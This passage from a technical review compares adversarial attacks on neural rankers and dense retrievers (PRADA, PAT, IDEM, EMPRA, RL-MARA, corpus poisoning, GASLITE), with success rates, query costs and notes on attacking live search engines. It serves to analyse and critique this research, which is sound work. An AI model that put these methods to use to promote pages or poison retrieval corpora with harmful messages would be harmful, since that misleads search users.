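The share of passages that rose is a weak measure at the bottom of a list, where passages have almost no room to fall. For example, a HotFlip baseline's triggers raised 75.2% of passages on MiniLM, but by only 12 places on average, and none reached the top 100. The 47.2% in the second row is out of line with the other figures and hard to explain, since almost as many passages reached the top 100 as in the first row.

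The triggers worked almost as well on BERT-Large as on its substitute, but much less well on MiniLM than on its substitute. The share of passages that reached the top 100 was 22.0% on the substitute for BERT-Large and 21.6% on BERT-Large itself. For MiniLM, it fell from 25.8% on the substitute to 15.2% on the target. MiniLM's substitute had the higher top-ten overlap with its target, so overlap was a poor guide to how well triggers would transfer.

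The substitute for MiniLM worked nearly as well on BERT-Large as BERT-Large's own substitute did. Triggers from BERT-Large's substitute lost more than half of their effect on MiniLM, with 6.0% of passages in the top 100 instead of 15.2%. The results don't explain this asymmetry, and with only two targets it could reflect a peculiarity of either.

Imitating the target improved the attack. Liu, Kang and colleagues also ran PAT with a ranker trained on MS MARCO's human labels, without any of the target's output. Its triggers brought 2.4% of passages into MiniLM's top 50, compared with 10.2% for triggers from the imitation model.

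They also transferred the collisions of Song and colleagues, which they built on another BERT ranker. On that ranker, collisions without a fluency limit did best, with 13.4% of passages in the top 100, compared with 9.1% for those written from a language model's suggestions. On BERT-Large, the unrestricted collisions did worse, with 1.8% compared with 8.2%. This may be because unrestricted nonsense exploits quirks of the model it was optimised on, while ordinary words affect many rankers similarly. But PAT's own triggers transferred better without their penalties, so fluency doesn't always help transfer.

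The best position for the triggers also depended on the penalties. The complete attack's triggers brought 17.2% of passages into MiniLM's top 100 when placed at the end of the passage, 15.2% at the front and 9.6% in the middle. Without penalties, the front was best, at 33.4% compared with 24.0% for the end. None of these triggers was nearly as effective as copying the query to the front of the passage.

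### When the copy is poor

The substitutes so far were trained on thousands of queries, all in the style of the target's training queries. Chen and colleagues reran both attacks on the MiniLM ranker with three substitutes. Two were the substitutes mentioned earlier, one trained on the target's rankings for 6,837 queries and the other on its rankings for 200. The third was trained on Natural Questions, without using the target's output. PRADA could change up to 20 tokens, and PAT could add up to 12. The table covers passages that started between ranks 51 and 100.

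| Substitute's training data | Top-ten overlap with target | PRADA: success rate | PRADA: places gained | PAT: success rate | PAT: places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings for 6,837 queries | 73.1% | 77.9% | 23.2 | 89.6% | 41.9 |
| Rankings for 200 queries | 41.0% | 69.6% | 17.4 | 61.9% | 12.5 |
| Natural Questions only | 27.3% | 71.5% | 19.1 | 51.1% | 2.0 |

PAT was nearly useless with the last substitute. Only about half of the passages rose, and the average gain was two places. This substitute hardly resembled the target, since even BM25 shared 22.8% of the target's top ten.

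PRADA lost much less, and it did slightly better with the unrelated substitute than with the one trained on 200 queries. This is probably because PRADA can choose only among a few near-synonyms of each word, so a bad gradient can do less harm. In PAT, the substitute influences every word of the trigger. PRADA's best success rate here, 77.9%, is still below the 91.4% that Wu and colleagues reported for passages, although the target model and the choice of passages also differed.

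PRADA had a negligible effect on passages from the bottom of a list of 1,000. With the best substitute, it raised them 65 places on average, and 0.02% reached the top ten. PAT brought 20.1% of them into the top 50, twice the share in its original experiment on the same ranker, possibly because the triggers were longer. With the Natural Questions substitute, that share fell to 0.7%.

PAT's original substitute also started from Natural Questions, but it was then trained on MiniLM's rankings, and its triggers worked. Data from elsewhere can therefore help prepare a substitute, but it did not replace querying the target.

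*EMPRA* draws a related distinction between attacks that imitate a particular target and those that use a generic ranker trained on public data. It warns that text tailored to one substitute may work less well on other rankers. Results from IDEM, an attack by Chen and colleagues, support this. In IDEM, a language model writes the sentence, and the substitute is used only to select and place it. Even with the Natural Questions substitute, a version that chose among up to 500 sentences moved 65.3% of the passages ranked 51 to 100 into the top ten. The substitute only had to identify a sentence that resembled the query, which a mediocre ranker can do.

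Other studies have also found, as Wu and colleagues did, that black-box attacks do nearly as well as white-box ones. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* reports similar performance for the two versions of its attack on MS MARCO, where the substitute model had an MRR@10 of 35.4 and the target had 38.6. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2024) reports a similar result for an attack that combines edits of several sizes.

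The second paper notes that its substitute was trained on the same kind of queries as the target, and that such queries are hard to obtain in practice. When the substitute was trained on a different distribution of queries, the attack was weaker but still worked. The finding that black-box attacks perform nearly as well as white-box attacks therefore applies to attackers who have a large and representative set of queries.

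### What the queries cost

Almost all the queries for a single attack are used to train the substitute. For PRADA, Wu and colleagues use the test queries of each collection, which Chen and colleagues count as 6,837 for the passage collection. PAT uses 6,980. After training, PRADA makes up to 20 checks per passage or 50 per document, while PAT makes none.

The comparison changes when the attacker reuses the substitute model. The query totals in the table include one query per passage to see the current ranking, plus the training queries and any checks.

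| Passages attacked | PRADA, at most | PAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,858 | 6,981 |
| 100 | 8,937 | 7,080 |
| 1,000 | 27,837 | 7,980 |

For full documents, PRADA's checks add up faster. The 1,800 documents in the main experiment allowed for as many as 90,000 of them.

On a search engine, the number of page requests also depends on how many results an attack needs for each query. PRADA's training uses the top 100. If the engine shows ten results per page, that takes ten requests per query, or 68,370 in total. PAT uses the top 25, which fit on three pages, and four extra passages, which could come from the rest of the third page or from later pages. If they all came from the third page, PAT would need 20,940 requests in total. An engine that limits automated queries could slow either attack down, but an attacker could still complete either one by spreading the requests over several weeks.

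The experiment with 200 queries shows that a tighter limit would weaken PAT more than PRADA. With 97% fewer training queries, PAT's average gain fell from 42 places to 12.5, while PRADA's fell from 23 to 17.

### Checking every word on a live search engine

In the experiments, checking an edit takes one run of the ranker on the changed text. A real search engine ranks the version of a page in its index, so an attacker would have to publish the edit, wait for the engine to fetch the page again and update its index, and then repeat the query to see the new rank.

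PRADA has to run its checks one after another, because each one starts from the best text so far. Attacking a document could therefore take up to 50 rounds, which would last up to 50 days if the engine took a day to re-index the page, or up to 50 weeks if it took a week. A passage with 20 candidate words would need up to 20 days or 20 weeks. Restoring a rejected word need not add a round, since the attacker can publish the restoration with the next edit.

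Over such a period, the rank would also move for other reasons, such as new pages, edits by competitors or an update to the ranker. The attacker could not tell these movements from the effect of a synonym. If a useless edit had a 10% chance of coinciding with an unrelated rise, PRADA would keep five of 50 useless edits on average. It would also reject some helpful edits that coincided with an unrelated fall. Repeating each measurement would reduce these errors but take more time.

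The check also requires the page to appear in the displayed results. Wu and colleagues assume that attackers choose targets from these results. If the page ranks below them, or an edit removes it from the candidates that the first stage retrieves, the attacker gets no rank to compare.

An attacker could avoid the delays by running the checks on the substitute and publishing only the finished page. The result would then depend on how closely the substitute's rankings match the target's, as in PAT. The main PRADA results don't measure this version of the attack.

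PAT suits a live engine better in this respect. It needs the text of the page and the top results for the query, but not the page's position, and the attacker publishes only once. However, the attacker learns whether the trigger worked only after publishing. In the main experiments, about four out of five passages stayed outside the top 100 on BERT-Large, and about five out of six on MiniLM.

Neither paper reports a test on a deployed search engine, including Bing, the source of MS MARCO's queries. Wu and colleagues leave an attack on a real engine to future work, and Liu, Kang and colleagues write that they limited harm by not exposing failures that affect real users. PRADA's targets were BERT rankers, Conv-KNRM and Duet, all trained for the experiments, and PAT's were two models that anyone can download.

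Liu, Kang and colleagues say that ranking models like those used by Google and Amazon are vulnerable. Their results make this plausible for the neural ranker inside a search engine. The results don't show that a page would rise in the final rankings, because the engine can also use links, filter spam and replace its ranker after the attacker has copied it.

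## How much the gradient contributes

PRADA uses a gradient, but it also tests each new word on the target model and keeps only the words that help. Other attacks add words from the query, which tend to raise a document's score however the attacker finds them. Researchers can measure the gradient's contribution with an ablation, which removes the gradient and leaves the rest of the attack in place, or by comparing the attack with one that never used a gradient.

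### PRADA with parts removed

PRADA uses the substitute model's gradient twice, first to choose which words to attack and then to shift their embeddings before it picks a synonym. Wu and colleagues tested one version that attacked randomly chosen words and another that shifted the embeddings at random. A third version kept both uses of the gradient but dropped the final stage, so it replaced every chosen word with the word nearest to the shifted embedding, whether or not that was a synonym, and never checked the document's rank. The last version shifted the embeddings at random and also dropped the final stage.

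| Version | Success rate, documents | Success rate, passages |
|---|---|---|
| Full PRADA | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| Random shift | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| Random choice of words | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| No synonym limit or rank check | 39.6% | 47.8% |
| No synonym limit or rank check, random shift | 5.8% | 10.6% |

With the final stage in place, the random shift lowered the success rate on documents by two percentage points, or about 36 of the 1,800, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the final stage, the same change cut the success rate from 39.6% to 5.8%. The gradient therefore leads to better words, but the final stage almost completely makes up for losing it.

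The main reason is probably the number of attempts. PRADA needs only one success in up to 50. If the attempts were independent, as in the earlier calculation, the success rates would imply these chances for each one:

| Version | Chance per attempt, documents (50 attempts) | Chance per attempt, passages (20 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Full PRADA | 6.6% | 11.5% |
| Random shift | 5.7% | 11.0% |
| Random choice of words | 3.9% | 9.7% |

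On documents, choosing words at random lowers the chance per attempt by about 40%, but the success rate falls by only 11 points. A success rate close to 100% can therefore hide a large difference in the quality of the proposals, although the per-attempt figures aren't estimates of the true chances, partly because some words have no acceptable synonym to try. Wu and colleagues also varied the number of attacked words from 10 to 60 and found that attacking more words made a rise more likely, as expected under this explanation.

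The short list of synonyms probably also limits how much the gradient contributes. PRADA uses the shifted embedding only to choose which synonym to try. If a word has just one acceptable synonym, PRADA tries the same one whether the shift is random or guided by the gradient.

### What the ablation leaves open

No version removes both uses of the gradient and keeps the final stage. Such a version would show most directly what synonyms and rank checks achieve by themselves. If the two losses in the second table combined by multiplication, removing both uses would leave a chance per attempt on documents of about 3.4% and a success rate of about 82%. This is only a guess, because the losses could overlap or reinforce each other.

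The final stage also combines a limit to synonyms with a rank check, and Wu and colleagues removed both together. Some of the drop from 96.7% to 39.6% could come from replacements that were not synonyms and damaged the text. The rest would come from keeping replacements that lowered the rank.

The success rate also can't show whether the gradient helps documents rise further. The share of changed words might have shown this, since a version with worse proposals should keep fewer of those proposals. But all three versions with a rank check changed the same share of words, 4.0% in documents and 7.8% in passages. This is surprising, and the paper doesn't comment on it.

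A rise of one place can mean little, as some simpler baselines show. Overwriting the first 50 words with random words raised 65.9% of documents, more than PRADA did with its gradient but without its final stage. Overwriting the last 50 raised only 10.7%. On passages, where the baselines overwrote 20 words, overwriting the first words raised 9.3% and overwriting the last raised 20.7%. These baselines changed about three times as many words as PRADA, and it is unclear why random words at the start of a web page help so often.

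Query words are another complication, because a synonym that replaces a document word can also be a query word. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the query asks at what age a parent can wear a baby in a carrier. The attacked passage starts at rank 88, and its first word is "carry". With two of the three substitute models, PRADA changed "carry" to "wear", and the passage rose to ranks 27 and 28. With the third, it did not change "carry", and the passage reached only rank 65. The versions also differ in a few other words, but the query word is the most likely reason for the gap.

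### Repeating the query

Wu and colleagues' keyword-stuffing baseline, which overwrites a run of words with query terms, shows how effective an attack can be when it uses query words but no model.

| Method | Success rate, documents | Words changed | Success rate, passages | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query words | 93.1% | 12.8% | 99.5% | 24.0% |
| Words from higher-ranked documents | 70.9% | 12.9% | 59.9% | 24.3% |
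| PRADA | 96.7% | 4.0% | 91.4% | 7.8% |

PRADA beats plain repetition by 3.6 points on documents but trails it by 8.1 on passages. Wu and colleagues attribute the passage result to exact matches with the query, which have a large effect in a short text. In their example about the Japanese government, repetition moved the page to rank 38, nearly as high as PRADA's 35. PRADA's main advantage is that it changes about a third as many words and doesn't repeat the query in a block.

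Words taken from higher-ranked documents did much worse than query words, although they were probably on topic. This suggests that the query's exact words matter more than its general subject.

Chen and colleagues used an even simpler baseline, which adds the query once at the start of the passage. Every passage moved up, whether it began at ranks 51 to 100 or in the last five of a list of 1,000. Of the passages that began in the last five, 47.8% reached the top ten.

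The gradient-based attack by Wang and colleagues did better than that on the lowest-ranked passages, reaching 61.5% with the best substitute. This is good evidence that a gradient can find something more effective than the query itself. The advantage depended on the substitute being a close copy of the target, since the figure was 17.7% or less with the two poorer substitutes.

The attack succeeds partly because it finds query words on its own. In the baby-carrier example, its trigger included "wear", "worn" and "aged". The search was slow, taking Chen and colleagues nearly 800 hours on one graphics processor for 5,000 passages, or almost ten minutes each.

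*EMPRA* tested whether its triggers transfer between rankers. The triggers came from a substitute model trained to imitate a MiniLM ranker. With them, 81.3% of the passages in the easier group reached the top ten on MiniLM, and 83.6% did on a ranker built from ELECTRA, a different language model. This fits the view that the triggers work by adding words related to the query, which should help on both rankers. Triggers that exploited MiniLM's peculiarities should have done worse on ELECTRA. However, both rankers learned from the same MS MARCO data, so they could also share weaknesses unrelated to query words.

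### One word, with and without a gradient

The one-word attack by Karmakar and colleagues comes closer to a controlled comparison, because all its variants use the same word, the query center. The simplest variant inserts this word at the start of the passage, and another uses it to replace the most similar word in the passage. Neither needs access to the ranker. The gradient variant, described earlier, keeps the best of 20 positions.

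| Ranker and queries | Start | Replace similar word | Gradient and 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2019 | 56.6% | 38.1% | 91.0% |
| BERT, 2020 | 44.2% | 30.9% | 87.1% |
| monoT5, 2019 | 57.5% | 53.8% | 65.2% |
| monoT5, 2020 | 50.2% | 45.5% | 59.5% |

The gradient variant's success rate was 34 to 43 percentage points higher than that of insertion at the start on BERT, but only eight or nine points higher on monoT5. The gap in average gain was also larger on BERT. With the 2019 queries, the gradient variant gained an average of 13.0 places on BERT and the start variant 8.2, compared with 11.8 and 9.2 on monoT5.

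The whole difference can't be attributed to the gradient, because this variant also gets 20 attempts and the others get one. If every position had the same 56.6% chance of success as the start, independently of the others, trying two positions would succeed 81% of the time and trying three 92% of the time. An attacker who tried 20 random positions might therefore match the gradient variant on BERT. In a passage of 58 words, 20 positions are about a third of the places where a word could go, so a random selection would often include a good one.

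Karmakar and colleagues didn't test random positions, so we can't use the table to separate the gradient's effect from that of the trials. Wang and colleagues found that the start of a page worked better than the positions with the largest gradients, which is another reason to doubt how much the gradient contributes.

The small gain on monoT5 suggests that the word's position affects that ranker less. If the word fails at the start of a passage, it usually fails at the other 20 positions too, so trying them helps little.

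The replacement variant did worst on both rankers, possibly because it sometimes removes a useful word. The query center is close, on average, to all the query's words, so the most similar word in the passage may itself be a query word, and replacing it would then add one match but remove another.

### Sentences from a language model

IDEM, the attack by Chen and colleagues, shows how well an attack can do without using gradients to write the text. It uses BART, a language model that can fill gaps in a text. BART receives the query, a short opening phrase, a blank and the target passage, and fills the blank with a sentence that fits between the query and the passage. The attack samples 50 sentences at a time and keeps those that are short enough, up to a limit of 100 or 500.

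IDEM still uses a substitute model's scores, though not its gradients, to choose a sentence and decide where to insert it in the passage. This requires scoring many versions of the passage, but on the substitute instead of the target. A four-sentence passage has five possible positions, so 500 candidate sentences produce 2,500 versions to score.

Raising the limit from 100 to 500 candidate sentences increased the share of passages ranked 51 to 100 that reached the top ten. The share rose from 77.9% to 87.4% with the best substitute, and from 57.3% to 65.3% with a ranker trained only on Natural Questions.

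How the sentences were written also made a large difference. With up to 100 sentences and the best substitute, changing the opening phrase could lower the top-ten share from 77.9% to 60.9%, or from 41.4% to 20.0% for passages at the bottom of lists of 1,000. T5 did nearly as well as BART, at 75.3% for the easier group, but a version of GPT-2 trained to fill blanks reached only 45.7%.

IDEM's results don't separate the effect of the query's words from that of good writing. BART is given the query and can repeat it as a statement. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* points out that IDEM makes no attempt to avoid query terms. On passages ranked 51 to 100, IDEM's best top-ten rate is 87.4%, almost the same as the 86.9% from copying the query to the front of the passage. Much of IDEM's success may come from the same word matches, placed in a more natural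 sentence.

### Moving a sentence towards the query

EMPRA uses a gradient to write its text, but the gradient doesn't come from a ranker. The attack starts with a sentence from the target document and an anchor, which is the query, the top-ranked document or the most similar sentence in that document. A sentence encoder turns both into vectors, and the attack moves the sentence's vector towards the anchor's by raising their cosine similarity.

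If s is the sentence's vector and a the anchor's, the gradient of the similarity with respect to s is

(1/‖s‖) · (a/‖a‖ − cos(s, a) · s/‖s‖).

The expression in the second brackets is the anchor's direction minus its component along s. For s = (1, 0) and a = (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the gradient is (0, 0.8). A step along the gradient turns s towards a. The attacker knows both vectors, so this calculation doesn't involve the target model or a substitute.

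To keep the new sentence close to the old one, the attack limits each number in the gradient to between −0.01 and 0.01, then multiplies it by a step size of 0.1, so over 25 steps no number in the vector can move by more than 0.025. A second component turns the shifted vector back into words by repeatedly revising a draft until the draft's vector is close to the shifted one.

The attack then tries each new sentence at every position and chooses among the results much as IDEM does, with equal weight on coherence and relevance. For a four-sentence passage and three anchors, it generates 12 new sentences and 60 versions of the passage, far fewer than IDEM's 2,500. *EMPRA* attributes its stronger results to the anchors, because the new sentences borrow from the document that the target model already ranks first. To use that document, the attacker must be able to see the target model's top result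 for the query.

The relevance score can come from a substitute or from any other ranker. *EMPRA* tested six, and the share of passages ranked 51 to 100 that reached the top ten depended on which one the attack used:

| Ranker that scores the candidates | Its MRR@10 on MS MARCO | Passages reaching top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target, 6,837 queries | 37.0 | 95.6% |
| Copy of the target, 200 queries | 23.0 | 83.1% |
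| MPNet, trained on Natural Questions | 19.6 | 85.2% |
| DistilBERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 16.6 | 84.4% |
| T5, trained on other question and sentence data | 18.9 | 82.5% |
| BERT, trained on Natural Questions | 21.0 | 74.3% |

Using a close copy of the target added at least ten points. Among the other five rankers, ranking quality hardly mattered. The DistilBERT model ranks worse than BM25, which scores 18.4, but it chose better sentences than the BERT model that scored highest among the four rankers trained without the target's rankings. *EMPRA* concludes that the benefit of imitating the target doesn't justify the effort when targets change often.

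### The attacks on one target

Both Chen and colleagues and *EMPRA* attacked the same MiniLM ranker, with five passages for each of 1,000 queries in each difficulty group. The table gives the share of passages that reached the top ten when the attack used a good copy of the target and when it used the BERT ranker trained on Natural Questions. The last two methods use no ranker, so their figures are the same in both cases.

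| Attack | Ranks 51–100, good copy | Ranks 51–100, unrelated ranker | Ranks 996–1,000, good copy | Ranks 996–1,000, unrelated ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 3.5% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAT | 30.6% | 2.7% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 81.3% | 43.4% | 61.5% | 17.7% |
| IDEM, 500 sentences | 87.4% | 65.3% | 54.3% | 29.1% |
| EMPRA | 95.6% | 74.3% | 64.9% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4 rewrite | 65.0% | 65.0% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
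| Query at the front | 86.9% | 86.9% | 47.8% | 47.8% |

When the ranker is a poor copy of the target, the attacks that take their gradients from it lose the most effectiveness. In the easier group, PAT loses more than nine-tenths of its top-ten rate and the attack by Wang and colleagues loses almost half. IDEM and EMPRA still lose about a quarter because they need a ranker to choose and place the sentences.

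The GPT-4 row comes from *EMPRA*, which asked a 2023 version of the model to rewrite each document to rank higher while keeping its content. This method uses no substitute model, gradient or trials on the target, yet it moved far more passages into the top ten than PRADA or PAT did. In both groups, copying the query to the front of the document beat every attack that used the unrelated ranker.

The attacks in the table are allowed to change the text in such different ways that comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. PRADA can only replace words with synonyms, while most of the others add new text, so it would probably do worse than they do even with a perfect gradient.

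Chen and colleagues reran PRADA, PAT and the attack by Wang and colleagues, using the public code and published settings. They report that PRADA's success rate came close to the original figures on some samples of documents, particularly when the target was a weaker ranker. The results in *EMPRA* for these attacks and for IDEM match theirs after rounding, so *EMPRA* probably reused their figures rather than replicating the results independently.

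*EMPRA* also tested the attacks on ELECTRA, where the ranking of the methods changed slightly. When the texts were built using the good copy of MiniLM, the attack by Wang and colleagues brought 73.5% of the lowest-ranked passages into the top ten, ahead of EMPRA at 66.8% and IDEM at 56.3%. When they were built using the unrelated ranker, EMPRA led with 35.8%, against 20.7% for Wang and colleagues' attack. A ranker's gradient can still produce the strongest attack on hard targets if it comes from a good enough copy.

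### Learning which edits to combine

RL-MARA, the method in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks*, uses both the gradients and the scores of a substitute model. A first network takes the gradient at each word of the document and selects a word, phrase or sentence attack for that position, or no attack. Existing methods then generate the edits: PRADA for words, PLAT (an attack on text classifiers) for phrases, and PAT for sentences. A second network selects edits one at a time until they reach a 25-word budget.

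The two networks learn by reinforcement learning, which means trying sequences of edits and favouring those that earn a high reward. If an edit lowers the substitute's score, the reward is −1. Otherwise it is

(rise in score) / (words changed) + 0.2 × naturalness,

where naturalness is the sum of two ratings from ChatGPT, each between 0 and 1, for similarity and fluency. Dividing by the number of words stops long edits from winning on length alone. A sentence of six words that raises the score by 0.6 earns 0.1 from the first term, while one word that raises it by 0.2 earns 0.2.

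The experiments gave every method the same 25-word budget, which removes one problem with the earlier comparison between PRADA and keyword stuffing. These are the results for full MS MARCO documents with a BERT ranker as the target:

| Attack | Ranks 30–60: reached top ten | Last five of 100: reached top ten | Last five of 100: places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query words | 84.3% | 23.6% | 68.2 |
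| PRADA | 69.3% | 9.6% | 55.9 |
| PAT | 78.1% | 18.3% | 60.3 |
| IDEM | 85.6% | 25.8% | 69.6 |
| RL-MARA, greedy version | 88.3% | 31.3% | 78.3 |
| RL-MARA | 90.2% | 36.9% | 88.1 |

With equal budgets, random words from the query did better than PRADA and PAT on every measure in the table. The same was true on ClueWeb09. Five of PRADA's six authors also worked on this paper, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain its poor results.

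RL-MARA beat all of them, but how much the gradient contributed is unknown, because every version tested takes the gradient as input and none replaces it with random numbers. Learning a sequence of edits gave a top-ten rate of 36.9% for the lowest-ranked documents, compared with 31.3% for the greedy version, which applies edits in order of the first network's confidence. A version limited to one size of edit per document reached 23.9%, so combining sizes helped more than learning the sequence.

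Karmakar and colleagues mention *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2025), which uses large language models, and RL-MARA as attacks that succeed almost 100% of the time but are not designed to minimise the edits. On a BERT ranker, keyword stuffing with 25 words already has a 100% success rate for documents ranked between 30 and 60.

PRADA's top-ten rate also varies greatly between the two sets of experiments. It brought 69.3% of documents into the top ten here and 3.5% of passages in the tests by Chen and colleagues, although its average gains were similar, at 26 and 23 places. The documents here started higher in the list, and the target model, text length and word budget also differed. A top-ten rate from one paper is therefore a poor guide to how the same attack would compare in another.

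## Experiments on dense retrievers and language-model rankers

A dense retriever gives each document one fixed vector, so a passage whose vector is close to those of many queries can be retrieved for thousands of them, including ones the attacker has never seen. A language-model ranker writes out its ranking instead of comparing fixed vectors, so the attacker optimises the probability that the model writes a particular ranking.

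### One vector for many queries

To promote a passage for one query, the attacker changes its words so that its vector a moves towards the query's vector q, which raises the dot product q · a. For n queries, the attacker maximises the average

(1/n) Σ qᵢ · a = q̄ · a,

where q̄ is the average of the query vectors. However many queries there are, the attacker has a single target, q̄. HotFlip's estimate then proposes word swaps, as in other attacks.

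Suppose the attacker knows two queries, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), so q̄ is (0.5, 0.5). Later, a user enters a third query, C = (0.6, 0.8). For each query, the best genuine passage scores 0.9.

| Vector of the inserted passage | Average over A and B | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| (1.4, 1.4) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.96 |

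A passage at (0.7, 0.7) points in the same direction as q̄ and ranks first for C, a query the attack didn't use. But it ranks below the genuine passages for both known queries, because a high average score doesn't guarantee a high score on any one query. A passage at (1, 0) has a lower average score but ranks first for A.

The vector (1.4, 1.4) points the same way as (0.7, 0.7) but is twice as long, and it ranks first for all three queries. Length helps only when the retriever uses the dot product, because cosine similarity gives both vectors the same scores.

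Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, derive the average as an estimate of the attacker's actual goal, a high probability that at least one inserted passage reaches the top k results for a query on the chosen subject. That probability depends on the competing passages, which the attacker may not know, whereas the average requires only a sample of queries.

When attackers insert several passages, no known algorithm can efficiently find the best set in general, so they divide the queries into groups with similar vectors and write one passage for each group. In the example, a passage at (1, 0) would rank first for A and one at (0, 1) would rank first for B, but neither would rank first for C.

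### Inserting a passage and editing one

Most attacks on dense retrievers insert new passages into the collection, a method called corpus poisoning. This is realistic wherever outsiders can add text, as on Wikipedia, Reddit or the open web. An inserted passage has no original to resemble, so the attacker faces no similarity threshold or cap on changed words. The basic attacks don't require fluency either, and they produce strings of mostly unrelated words and word pieces.

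Studies of corpus poisoning also measure success differently, by counting queries instead of documents. They report the share of queries for which at least one inserted passage appears in the top results, usually the first 10 or 20.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* edits existing documents instead. According to Li and colleagues, it selects words by their gradients and replaces them with synonyms, much as PRADA does. Most of an edited page's words stay the same, which probably keeps its vector close to the original subject, so an attack that works with inserted passages may not work with edits.

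Some attacks fall between the two. The attacker writes a readable message, keeps it fixed, and optimises only the words after it, with no constraint on what those words can be.

### The first results and a reproduction

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) inserted between one and 500 passages of 50 tokens each. Their two main collections were Natural Questions (NQ), with 2.7 million passages, and MS MARCO. They started from random passages in the collection, optimised them with HotFlip on training queries, and measured success on separate test queries.

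They attacked five dense retrievers, with full access to each model. Contriever was trained on text without labelled questions, and Contriever-ms is the same model after further training on MS MARCO. DPR-nq and DPR-mul are versions of the retriever by Karpukhin and colleagues, the first trained on NQ and the second on several datasets. ANCE, like the DPR models, was trained on labelled questions.

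Li and colleagues reran the published code in 2025. The table gives the share of NQ test queries with an inserted passage in the top 20, first as Zhong and colleagues reported it and then from the rerun.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2%, then 80.1% | 98.1%, then 97.2% | 99.4%, then 99.2% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5%, then 48.4% | 52.5%, then 84.0% | 80.9%, then 96.0% |
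| ANCE | 1.0%, then 1.0% | 14.7%, then 14.3% | 34.3%, then 34.5% |
| DPR-mul | 0.0%, then 0.0% | 10.6%, then 7.0% | 28.3%, then 24.4% |
| DPR-nq | 0.0%, then 0.0% | 3.8%, then 1.3% | 18.8%, then 7.0% |

The rerun confirmed that Contriever is extremely easy to attack, that the other retrievers differ widely, and that more passages affect more queries. It did not confirm the figures for Contriever-ms. Li and colleagues suspect that the 0.5% is a typo, but they got no reply when they asked. A single typo can't explain the discrepancy, though, because the rerun gave higher figures for this retriever in every setting, including 95.3% instead of 34.9% for 50 passages on MS MARCO. For DPR-nq with 50 passages, the success rate in the rerun was less than half the reported rate.

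The MS MARCO results may come from only a few dozen queries. Li and colleagues list 6,980 test queries, but all five of their single-run results match multiples of 1/43 after rounding. This suggests they used the 43 judged queries of the 2019 TREC set.

With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the NQ collection, Zhong and colleagues affected at least half of the test queries on every retriever. The rerun stopped at 50 passages. Li and colleagues measured four hours per passage for the original code, so 500 passages would take about 2,000 hours on one graphics processor. Their faster version, which uses the average query vector, would take about 125 hours. It did better than the original code on the harder retrievers, reaching 43.4% on ANCE with 50 passages.

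Zhong and colleagues also attacked ColBERT, a retriever that keeps a separate vector for each token. Fifty passages of 50 tokens affected 11.5% of NQ queries, and lengthening the passages to 250 tokens raised this to 20.1%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that changing one token matters less when the score combines many vectors. On Contriever-ms, however, lengthening the passages beyond 20 tokens did not improve the attack further.

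None of the passages built for Contriever reached BM25's top 20. Passages optimised for BM25 itself ended up repeating a single word, such as "what", and did not reach the top 20 either.

The passages worked well on subjects far from their training queries. Zhong and colleagues used NQ questions to build 50 passages for Contriever, then inserted them into other collections. At least one appeared in the top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance and 76.1% of queries for scientific papers. But when they inserted only the passage written for the group of training questions closest to each query, the figure for scientific papers fell to 28.6%, so most of the success on that collection came from passages aimed at unrelated questions.

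### A stronger search and three levels of knowledge

Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that HotFlip is a weak search, so results obtained with it understate the danger. Their attack, GASLITE, averages the gradient over 50 versions of the text, each with one random token changed, which makes the estimate less dependent on the current wording. It then works through 20 positions, tests up to 128 candidates at each, and keeps the best. It also discards any candidate that would change when the retriever tokenises the text again. Removing any one of these three features lowered the success rate by 5% to 16%.

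GASLITE's search is no larger than that of the older attack by Zhong and colleagues. Over 100 rounds, GASLITE computes 5,000 gradients and tests about 256,000 texts, while the older attack takes 5,000 steps and tests 500,000 texts.

Ben-Tov and Sharif put a fixed harmful message at the start of each passage and optimised the 100 tokens after it. They attacked nine retrievers on the MS MARCO collection, with full access to each retriever. They counted a query as affected if an inserted passage reached the top ten results. Their experiments differ in what the attacker knows about the queries.

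When the attacker knew the exact query and inserted one passage for it, GASLITE's passage ranked first for every query on all nine retrievers. Simply adding the query after the message put the passage in the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever. The older HotFlip attack reached the top ten for 27% to 100% of queries and sometimes did worse than adding the query. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute HotFlip's weaker results mainly to retokenisation, which the attack did not account for because Zhong and colleagues had assumed that an attacker controls the tokens directly.

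In the second experiment, the attacker knew only the subject. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight subjects, including Harry Potter, optimised passages on half of the queries about each and tested them on the other half. Ten passages among 8.8 million affected more than half of the unseen queries, on average, for six of the nine retrievers. On the two Contriever models, a single passage affected all the unseen queries.

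The third attacker had 25,000 queries on all kinds of subjects and tried to affect any search. On most retrievers, 100 passages put at least one in the top ten for only 5% to 20% of unseen queries, and a single passage reached the top ten for almost none. The attack was much harder than Zhong and colleagues' results for Contriever would suggest, although they counted the top 20 rather than the top ten.

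A better search for words probably wouldn't improve GASLITE much. Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated an attack that places its vectors at the average of each group of queries, without having to find words that produce those vectors. GASLITE came close to that attack's success when the attacker knew the subject of the queries. The main limit is therefore how many queries one vector can match. An attack could still beat the simulated one, because the average is not always the best place for a passage, as the example with queries A and B shows.

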